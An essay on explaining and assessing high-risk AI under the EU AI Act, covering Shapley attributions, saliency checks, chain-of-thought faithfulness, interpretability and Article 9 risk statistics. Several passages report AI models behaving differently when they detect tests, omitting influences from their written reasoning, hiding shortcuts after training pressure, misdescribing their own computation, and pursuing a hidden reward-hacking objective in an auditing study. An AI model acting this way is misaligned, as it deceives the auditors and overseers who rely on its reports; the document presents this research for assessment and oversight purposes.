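Feature attribution is probably the most common way to explain a model that uses tabular data. It assigns each input, or feature, a share of the model's output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The software package SHAP made them popular in machine learning after 2017.

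Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the output one would expect from the model when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The share of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. In effect, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when it reveals *i*, and averages this change over every possible order.

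*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes Shapley values as the only attribution method with four properties. The shares assigned to the inputs add up to the right total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. These properties do not by themselves determine the correct explanation, because the formula also needs *v*(*S*), the value when only the inputs in *S* are present. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in their place.

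There are two main ways to fill in the unknown inputs. The interventional version uses values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses values only from people who share the known inputs.

### Two inputs that always agree

An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how the versions differ. A model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equal to 0 or 1. Both inputs are 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. The model ignores *x*₂ and outputs *x*₁. Its output is 1 for a person with 1 for both inputs, and its average output over the population is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the inputs is 0.5.

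| Known inputs | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ in the third row. Someone who knows that *x*₂ is 1 can infer that *x*₁ is also 1, and only the conditional version makes use of this. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. The interventional shares are

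*φ*₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
*φ*₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional shares are

*φ*₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
*φ*₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Weaker correlation has the same effect to a lesser degree. If the inputs agree with probability *p*, the conditional share of *x*₂ for this person is ½(*p* − ½). At *p* = 0.8, *x*₂ still gets 0.15 of the 0.5, although the model doesn't use it. The versions give the same result when the inputs are independent, which is rare in real data.

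*Beyond Demographic Parity* points out that the third property, that an unused input gets zero, holds only for the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued for that version on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, since dropping an input from a model is an intervention. The argument against the interventional version is that it runs the model on people who cannot exist. In the example, it needs the output for *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, a combination that nobody has. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some such combinations may be physically impossible.

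*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the choice between two versions of Shapley values depends on the use. It found that one worked better for credit risk, where an applicant needs to know how the model responds, and the other for biology, where a researcher wants to learn about relationships in the data. This seems right, but it means that an assessor who reads only "we used Shapley values" can't tell which question the provider answered. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already shown that the method has several incompatible forms, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes this choice as often "the most consequential" one. The 2026 paper proposes a reporting checklist, and an assessor could at least check whether a provider had filled it in.

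### When one of the inputs is a protected trait

Suppose the output 1 means "refuse the loan", *x*₁ records whether the applicant lives in a certain district, and *x*₂ records whether they belong to an ethnic minority. All the minority applicants live in the district, and no other applicants do. The model refuses every applicant from the district.

With the interventional version, the bank can report that ethnicity contributed nothing to the refusal. This describes the computation correctly, because changing the ethnicity field alone would not change the output. Yet the bank refuses every minority applicant and no one else. EU law can treat a neutral-looking rule with this effect as indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it.

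The conditional version gives ethnicity half the credit, which would at least alert an auditor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. But the conditional shares would also be 0.25 each if the model used ethnicity and ignored the district, so an auditor cannot use them to tell direct discrimination from indirect. *Null importance* (2026) makes this distinction by defining an input as causally irrelevant if forcing it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. By this definition, ethnicity is causally irrelevant to the model's output, although it predicts that output perfectly.

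An auditor who computed both versions would learn more than from either alone, but comparing refusal rates, 100 per cent against zero, would reveal the problem faster. Many providers remove protected traits from the inputs. The software then reports no share for ethnicity under either version, and the refusals stay the same.

LIME, a method similar to SHAP, alters a case many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. A provider could also exploit the artificial cases that both methods generate, including impossible applicants. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected artificial ones. They showed that both methods could then attribute the model's outputs to an irrelevant input.

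### Whether the picture depends on the model

Many explanation methods for images produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. People tend to find a map convincing if it outlines the object. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

In their first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. One of the networks was Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier of the time. With random weights the network no longer recognises anything, so a map that reflects what it learned should change. Simple gradient maps and those from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, which draws sharp outlines, gave nearly the same map even with the upper layers randomised.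 Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a coat might carry the label "sandal". The network memorised the false labels, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps similar to those for a network trained on the correct labels.

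The checks are easy to run and repeat, which makes them attractive for a standard. But in 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that randomising from the top leaves much of the lower layers' activity in place, so some similarity between the maps is expected. They also found that noisy maps can score well because noise changes easily. Passing the checks rules out one kind of failure but does not show that a map is faithful.

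In a 2022 study, Adebayo's group tested whether explanations would reveal a network's reliance on false signals to someone who did not know what to look for, which is closer to what a hospital would ask. They deliberately trained networks, including some for X-rays, to rely on such signals. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to false signals that the network did not use. In the pneumonia example, an explanation might therefore reveal the scanner mark if it is a visible letter in one corner, but probably not if it is a slight difference in contrast.

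### Methods that disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied what happens when data scientists apply several explanation methods to the same model output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets covering criminal justice, credit, news articles and photographs.

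One measure of agreement between explanation methods was the overlap between the features they ranked as most important. If two methods each name five features and have three in common, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also required the shared features to have the same rank or the same direction of influence. The methods often disagreed, and they tended to disagree more on more complex models. In a further study with practitioners, most participants either settled conflicts by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method, or had no way to settle them.

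A provider who can choose among six explanation methods can pick the one that makes its system look best. Requiring the methods to agree would make this harder, and Schuster and Boge propose something similar. Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, requires different methods to give the same explanation in comparable contexts. Because all the methods might agree and still be wrong, their second criterion requires each method to give consistent explanations across related cases. They see the deeper difficulty as the lack of a "ground truth", a known correct explanation to compare with the method's answer. Without one, checking for consistency can reveal unstable explanations but cannot confirm that a stable one is correct.

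Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *MQG4AI*, accept this and treat unfaithful explanations as another risk for the provider to manage. They add a development checkpoint that scores the fidelity and robustness of LIME and SHAP explanations. The provider can record this score, but there is still no ground truth to check the explanations against.

### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

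In a 2024 paper, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that part of the trouble is mathematical. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the output minus a baseline, such as the average. Linearity is the fourth Shapley property. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, meet both conditions.

Suppose two models score loan applicants on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns €30,000 a score of 0.6, and both average 0.5 over the population. A slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first model but lower it in the second, perhaps because the second model learned an odd pattern from a few cases. Since income is the only input, completeness assigns it the whole difference from the average, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, in both models. An applicant who sees "+0.1 for income" therefore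 can't tell whether earning more would help.

The theorems extend this to many inputs and to any class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks. Suppose someone uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about how the output responds to small changes. Let the sensitivity be the probability of correctly answering "yes" and the specificity the probability of correctly answering "no". In the worst case

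sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1. This is a worst case, and the methods may do better on a real model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found them close to guessing in some of their experiments.

They recommend the more direct approach of defining the question and running the model repeatedly. The bank could enter the same application with an income of €31,000, €32,000 and so on, and report where the decision changes. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested. An authority could repeat the runs and would get the same answer from the same version of the model. The result does not show how the network combines its inputs, and changing one field may be unrealistic if other facts would change with it. But it is much stronger evidence for a conformity assessment than a chart of attributions.

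### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before or after it answers, which looks much more like an explanation. But this reasoning is also an output, and the model may have reached its answer in another way.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues steered two early chatbots towards wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one version, they gave worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a particular answer. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task, while the pattern of (A)s had a smaller effect. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer influenced in these ways, only one mentioned the influence.

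Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 by slipping hints into questions, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one option. They looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer and counted how often the reasoning mentioned it:

mention rate = answers changed with the hint mentioned / all answers changed by the hint

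The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Those models are now out of date, but the test is still useful because it has a ground truth. The researchers know the hint mattered because the answer changes without it.

The results look better when the model needs the written steps. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that does part of the computation. On tasks too hard to solve without written steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor. The distinction resembles the one ISO/IEC draws between a justification and a rationale. A bank that asks a chatbot for a paragraph explaining a refusal is more likely to get a justification than a rationale, because the model can decide a simple case without writing anything.

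Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

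A badly designed standard could have the same effect. If assessors counted how often a loan model's reasoning mentioned ethnicity, a provider could pass by training the model not to mention it. It is safer for assessors to test the decisions. Suppose an assessor changes only the names on 1,000 applications to names common in another ethnic group. If 60 decisions change, the model's reasoning might mention the name in only 15 of them, or 25 per cent. The 60 changed decisions would matter more to a court, and the assessor can find them without using the model's explanations.

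### Reading the parts of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by studying the computation itself. A major obstacle is that single neurons, the units of a network, seem to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic described one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

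Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's activity down into "features" with clearer meanings. In 2025 an Anthropic team used related tools to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The team could see that this explanation did not match the computation, which no one could have learned from the text alone. But the team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

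Repeatability was another weakness. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values. In one large test, about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same procedure correctly and describe the same model using different features.

Work from late 2026 suggests that researchers may have given up too early on interpreting individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and on this basis roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*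 (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The main benefit for standardisation is that neurons are part of the product. Two laboratories with the same weights would examine the same neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder adds another trained model with its own errors. However, each output depends on the interaction of many neurons. If one neuron in ten had no single main job and these exceptions fell at random, only about 35 per cent of chains of ten neurons would be free of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Someone who knew every neuron's job might still not know what the neurons do in combination, just as someone with a list of a company's staff and their duties might not know how it decides on a loan.

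### What would count as conformity evidence

To support a conformity assessment, interpretability would need a defined property, a method that others can repeat and a criterion for the result, as the helmet test has. "The network does not use the scanner mark" is a suitable property. An assessor could look for the neurons that respond to the mark, switch them off and check whether the diagnoses change. Researchers already use such interventions routinely. The hard part is justifying a negative result, because failing to find the mark's influence could mean either that there is none or that the method missed it.

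Trials with planted faults could supply the missing error rates for explanation methods. An organiser could train 100 X-ray networks, make 50 of them rely on a hidden mark, and give all 100 to a laboratory without saying which are which. If the laboratory identifies 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags five of the others, an assessor knows that the method misses about one in ten faults of this kind. A criterion could then require, for example, that two laboratories reach that rate independently.

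Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small trial of this type in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This supports giving notified bodies more access than the ability to question a model. But some of the successful teams' evidence came from searching the training data, so their success was not due to interpretability tools alone, and one model is far too few to estimate an error rate.

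Faults that nobody thought to plant would remain untested. Retraining can also change what each neuron does, so a provider might have to repeat the work for every major update. For now, interpretability is most useful for finding suspicious behaviour that ordinary tests can then confirm.

### How regulators have responded

Regulators have mostly avoided requiring a particular explanation method. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a transparency guideline, which it says is not binding, to help companies until the harmonised standards are available.

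Financial supervisors have examined the problem more closely, because banks already work under rules for managing the risks of their models. *Managing explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It found that these rules seldom mention explainability explicitly but imply it through requirements on documentation, validation and independent review. A bank would struggle to meet these requirements for a deep network, and the paper warns that explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable.

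The paper proposes letting supervisors accept a model that nobody can fully explain if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. This is close to EASA's approach of reducing the risk that remains when people cannot fully explain how a model works. It differs from Rudin's preference for readable models, although a supervisor could still ask the bank to show that its opaque model performs better.

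For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or setting an output floor. Current international banking rules set this floor at 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. If that calculation gives €100 million and the AI model gives €60 million, the bank must still hold €72.5 million, and the supervisor does not need to know why the model's figure was lower.

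A floor works because an error in one direction is much more dangerous than an error in the other, and because the supervisor can fall back on a simpler calculation. Loan decisions have no single safe direction, because refusing more applicants protects the bank but harms people who would have repaid. The bank would need another safeguard for these decisions, such as a member of staff who can review and overturn refusals.

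## Risk management: the required process and the missing probabilities

Article 9 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to look for risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, take measures against them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. Both the Act and prEN 18228, the draft European standard for this duty, define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. With deep-learning systems, people can often describe a serious harm fairly well but have no reliable figure for its probability.

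### The steps in the draft

Take a program that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. Emergency triage is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Under the draft that CEN circulated in May 2026, the provider's managers need a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, competent staff, a plan, and a file for the records. The work then runs roughly in this order:

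1. The provider describes the intended purpose, including the conditions of use. Here that might be adults who walk into a hospital, with a nurse on duty. It also lists reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. A short-staffed hospital might use the program on children, or let it decide alone.
2. It identifies hazards, or potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people are exposed to them. The program might underrate chest pain that patients describe in unusual words, so that someone having a heart attack sits in the waiting room.
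3. It estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. The probability depends partly on whether anyone could still prevent the harm, such as a nurse who notices that the patient looks ill.
4. It compares each estimate with its risk acceptability criteria, the rules it has set for which risks it may accept.
5. It tests the system according to a written plan. Some tests may take place in real conditions, where participants may have to give informed consent.
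6. It reduces the risks in an order of preference. Article 9 puts safer design first, then protective measures for risks that design cannot eliminate, then information and training for users. The provider could retrain the model on more descriptions of chest pain, add a rule that sends all such patients to a nurse, and put a warning in the manual.
7. It judges whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after these measures, is acceptable for each hazard and for all hazards together. Twenty small risks could each be acceptable and still add up to too much.
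8. After the sale it collects information from hospitals, reviews it and acts on it, which may mean going back to the second step.

Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act gives no figures for these thresholds. For the triage program, a threshold might be that it misses no more than 1 per cent of urgent patients.

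### Objective criteria without levels

The draft, too, "does not specify acceptable risk levels", though it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The wording comes almost unchanged from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which follows nearly the same steps. But ISO 14971 has a separate clause on weighing a device's benefits against a residual risk that the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce, and the AI draft's contents list has no clause of that name.

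"Objective" seems to mean that the provider must have evidence for its criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and an informative annex covers its use in setting the criteria. Such evidence could show how many urgent patients nurses miss without the program, but not how many the public ought to tolerate. Yet the draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider must work out what those values are, and the notes recommend consultation to take different views into account.

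Article 9 limits this freedom a little by requiring the provider to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". The Commission's 2021 proposal had "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called that wording unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final wording is only slightly easier to apply, since engineers can nearly always make a model a little better by spending more on data. The provider therefore has to decide when to stop, largely by its own criteria.

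According to ETUC, the drafters finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Greece then took comments on the English text of the CEN draft from 7 May to 30 June 2026. Germany's DIN, which has withdrawn its English-only edition, ran its enquiry on a bilingual version from 11 September to 11 November. Translation is the most likely explanation for the later German dates, although DIN does not give a reason. CEN does not appear to have announced the result of the vote.

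If the vote were positive, CEN-CENELEC could publish the draft without a formal vote, even if some national bodies had objected to the missing risk levels. Otherwise, the draft would go back for revision, as the quality management draft did.

The catalogue entry for the CEN draft gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires. If the Commission then cited the standard as quickly as EN 18286, providers would have about five months to apply it before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

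### Risks to people and risks to an organisation

Many companies already have a risk management system, but it usually serves a different purpose. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes in February 2024, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) describes it as practical guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which some customers require of their suppliers, makes risk assessment part of a management system that auditors can certify.

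The purpose of risk management can change the decision. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants a year, and the bank loses €200 of profit on each. Repairing the model would cost €500,000 a year. If the bank considers only the risk to its profits, it should leave the fault alone, because the fault costs it €200,000 a year, less than the repair. If it considers the risk to people, the lost profit is irrelevant, and the harm to assess is that 1,000 applicants are denied a loan, perhaps because of where they live. A bank using ISO 31000 could make fair treatment one of its objectives, and many would, but the standard leaves this choice to the bank.

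ISO/IEC 42001 is better in this respect because it requires companies to assess the effects of their AI systems on individuals and society. But according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), it governs whether a company has an impact-assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested".

The Commission needed a standard about products and the people they affect. The Joint Research Centre also noted that guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO/IEC 23894 regardless of how it defines risk. The Centre expected the new standard to provide strong assurance that providers had dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks, and to require them to show through tests, metrics and thresholds that their measures work. It pointed to product safety standards as a model.

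JTC 21 followed that advice. Its draft covers ISO 31000 only in an informative annex and excludes risks faced by organisations, just as ISO 14971 excludes business risk.

Until prEN 18228 is finished, assessors have to use existing standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) bases its checks for Article 9 on ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. This is a reasonable stopgap if the assessor keeps checking who could get hurt, because a company can leave harm to people out of its own objectives.

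### Fundamental rights as probability and severity

ISO 14971 mainly concerns physical injury and similar damage. The AI draft extends "harm" to interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), citing an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, calls this unique among EU product standards and a new challenge for the bodies that assess conformity.

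The provider cannot estimate the probability of an interference with a right by counting complaints, because the interference may go unnoticed. The draft defines it as an impairment of the protection that the right provides, whether or not anyone suffers a loss, so it can be harder to notice than an injury to a patient. If a hospital employee uses the triage program to read a neighbour's records, that interferes with the neighbour's privacy even if the neighbour never learns of it.

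Severity has no obvious unit either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) mentions a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. Money can stand for some harms, but nobody has a price for damage to democracy or freedom of expression. When the Commission assessed the impact of the planned Act, it concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights.

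The usual alternative is to rank severity as low, medium or high. A ranking is often good enough to decide which problem to tackle first, and Gasiola and colleagues recommend it. The trouble starts when someone multiplies the ranks. Here are two invented risks, with the probability ranks 1 for rare and 2 for occasional:

| Risk | Severity | Probability | Product if severity runs 1, 2, 3 | Product if severity runs 1, 10, 100 |
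|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program reveals a patient's HIV status to an employer | High | Rare | 3 × 1 = 3 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Program gives poorer advice to patients with a regional accent | Medium | Occasional | 2 × 2 = 4 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

The accent problem is the greater risk on the first scale and the smaller one on the second. Both scales put the severities in the same order, so the provider cannot tell from the ranking which scale is right. The draft states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure, which avoids part of this difficulty. But then "combination" no longer means multiplication, and the provider has to decide what it means.

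Even the probability depends on which event is counted. If a chatbot gives harmful advice once in every million conversations and holds ten million a year, the probability of harm is 0.0001 per cent per conversation, but more than 99.99 per cent for at least one harmful conversation in the year. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking" by picking whichever probability suits them.

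The law also treats some rights as absolute, and the draft distinguishes these from qualified rights, which others may interfere with under certain conditions. For a qualified right such as privacy, a court considers whether the interference is necessary and proportionate, which depends on its purpose as well as its size. The ban on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, so a provider could not accept a violation on the grounds that it would be rare. But a provider also can't show that the probability of a violation is zero. The CEN draft's contents list includes an annex on who must respect a right and how to judge the extent of an interference, but the annex is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

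Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act can still accommodate measurement if assessors start with severity. A regulator would first identify the systems that could do grave harm and only then spend money estimating probabilities. This fits the Act's prohibitions, some of which apply however unlikely the harm is. It also avoids a weakness of expected (average) risk, which can be low for a catastrophe that is improbable enough. The approach works less well for Article 9. A provider judging residual risk already knows that its system could do serious harm, and still has to decide whether the probability is low enough.

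### How many clean trials it takes

A provider whose system has done no harm so far could estimate the probability of harm as zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards a provider for collecting little data. A better method is to calculate the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out.

Suppose the triage program makes a fatal mistake with probability *p* for each patient, and that the patients are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no such mistake among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

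(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an emergency department that sees 50,000 patients a year, it gives:

| Failure rate to rule out | Patients needed without a failure | Time at one department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
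| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60 years |

A good system can also fail this test. If the program's true failure rate were one in a million, a tenth of the one in 100,000 limit, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure among 300,000 patients. After one failure, the provider would need a total of about 474,000 patients to show with the same confidence that the rate is below the limit.

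Providers can measure the rate of common errors and compare it with a threshold. If a loan model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 representative cases, its error rate is 2 per cent, give or take about 0.3 points. Probabilities are missing mainly for rare, serious harms, which often worry people most.

Engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, published a paper on software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. A common limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand computers in parallel.

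Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. If two versions of a program each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had shown that separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To prove that two versions were independent enough, engineers would have to observe how often they failed together, which would again take far too long. Two neural networks trained on the same X-rays are at least as likely to share a weakness as two programs written by separate teams. The paper showed only that testing could not measure how safe such software was, not that it was unsafe.

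Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

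Large fleets have since made the first figure seem more attainable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by 2025. Crashes with minor injuries are also common enough that their rates can be compared with those of human drivers much sooner. But Waymo drove these miles on public roads with paying passengers, whereas Article 9 requires testing before the product goes on sale.

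### When the trials do not represent real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and that the system doesn't change. Distribution shift violates the second assumption, and ordinary practice often violates the other two.

Suppose the pneumonia network from the earlier sections has read 300,000 X-rays from 30 hospitals without a serious mistake. If mistakes occurred at random, this would rule out an error rate above one in 100,000. But if the network fails wherever the scanners leave no mark, all the images from one hospital succeed or fail together. The provider then has only 30 trials for this fault, and can rule out only that it affects more than about 10 per cent of hospitals. Testing another 10,000 images from each of the same hospitals would not lower that figure.

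The mix of patients can matter just as much. If the triage program fails with every infant but no other patient, and infants make up one in a million patients at the test hospitals, its true failure rate there is one in a million. A test on 300,000 patients would most likely include no infants. At a hospital where one patient in 100 is an infant, the failure rate would be 1 per cent, 10,000 times higher.

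A retrained model is strictly a new system, so the count of trials should restart from zero after each update. In practice, engineers assume that most of the old evidence still holds. This is often sensible, but the old trials cannot support that assumption.

Bisconti and Galisai accept that the likelihood of a hazard is hard to estimate for new kinds of model. They suggest that standards require providers to work through known types of failure, have independent teams attack the system, and release it in stages when nobody knows the right threshold. A hospital could, for example, have nurses check the program's output for the first 3,000 patients. Finding no serious mistakes would rule out a rate above one in 1,000 among similar patients. Staged release produces data from real use while limiting the number of people exposed, but it does not shorten the time needed to verify the rates in the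 lower half of the table.

Medical device makers have another way to proceed. Under ISO 14971, if a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, it lists the possible consequences and uses those to decide on its measures. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, goes further and has manufacturers assume that the software will fail. The probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) = 1 × P(harm, given failure)

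For the triage program, the second factor depends on whether a nurse catches the mistake, which a hospital can measure with planted cases. This is probably the most honest way to treat rare failures, since nobody has to invent a number. But a provider gets no credit for a better model, because it must assume that any model fails. The measured figure can also go out of date, because a nurse who has seen the program get a thousand patients right may stop checking.

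### Two providers of the same triage program

Even when errors are common enough to measure, providers can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose providers A and B sell triage programs, each tested on the same 10,000 patients, 500 of whom needed urgent care. Each program told 7,615 patients they could wait, including 15 who needed urgent care.

Provider A finds studies in which nurses working alone wrongly sent 0.2 per cent of all patients to the waiting room, and sets that rate as its limit. Its program made this error for 15 of 10,000 patients, or 0.15 per cent, so the provider accepts the risk and sells the program unchanged.

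Provider B consults patient groups and decides that its program may miss at most 1 per cent of urgent patients. The program missed 15 of 500, or 3 per cent, so as a protective measure B requires a nurse to recheck everyone the program marks as able to wait. In a further test, the nurses find 10 of the 15. The remaining five are 1 per cent of the urgent patients, so B accepts the risk.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
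|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients the program missed | 15 | 15 |
| Limit | 0.2% of all patients | 1% of urgent patients |
| Added measure | None | Nurse checks 7,615 patients |
| Urgent patients still missed | 15 | 5 |
| Expected misses per year at a department with 50,000 patients | 75 | 25 |

Both providers set a criterion, supported it with evidence, tested against it and recorded the result, so both could conform to the draft. An assessor could reject A's limit if the studies behind it were poor, but not just because B's is stricter. B's limit is also more lenient than it looks, because five misses among 500 patients are compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 2.3 per cent. B would have failed if it had applied its limit to that upper bound instead of the best estimate.

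There are good reasons to leave this choice open. B's measure takes about 760 nurse checks to find one more urgent patient, and in a crowded department those checks might delay care for everyone else. The right limit may therefore differ between hospitals, and it certainly differs between industries. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in moderating online content but not in supporting a diagnosis. A committee writing for all industries could not choose one number. ISO 14971 has also let manufacturers decide acceptable levels of risk since its first edition in 2000, and medical devices have not become unmanageable as a result, although many must also pass tests in their own standards.

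Laux and colleagues' objection to letting developers decide which risks are acceptable applies here too, and the developer also gains from a lenient limit. A saves its customers the cost of the nurse checks and can probably sell more programs. As with self-chosen robustness limits, a reader of the declaration of conformity can't tell a lenient limit from a strict one. This can happen even if A applies the draft properly, because comparing the program with nurses is a respectable way to set a limit.

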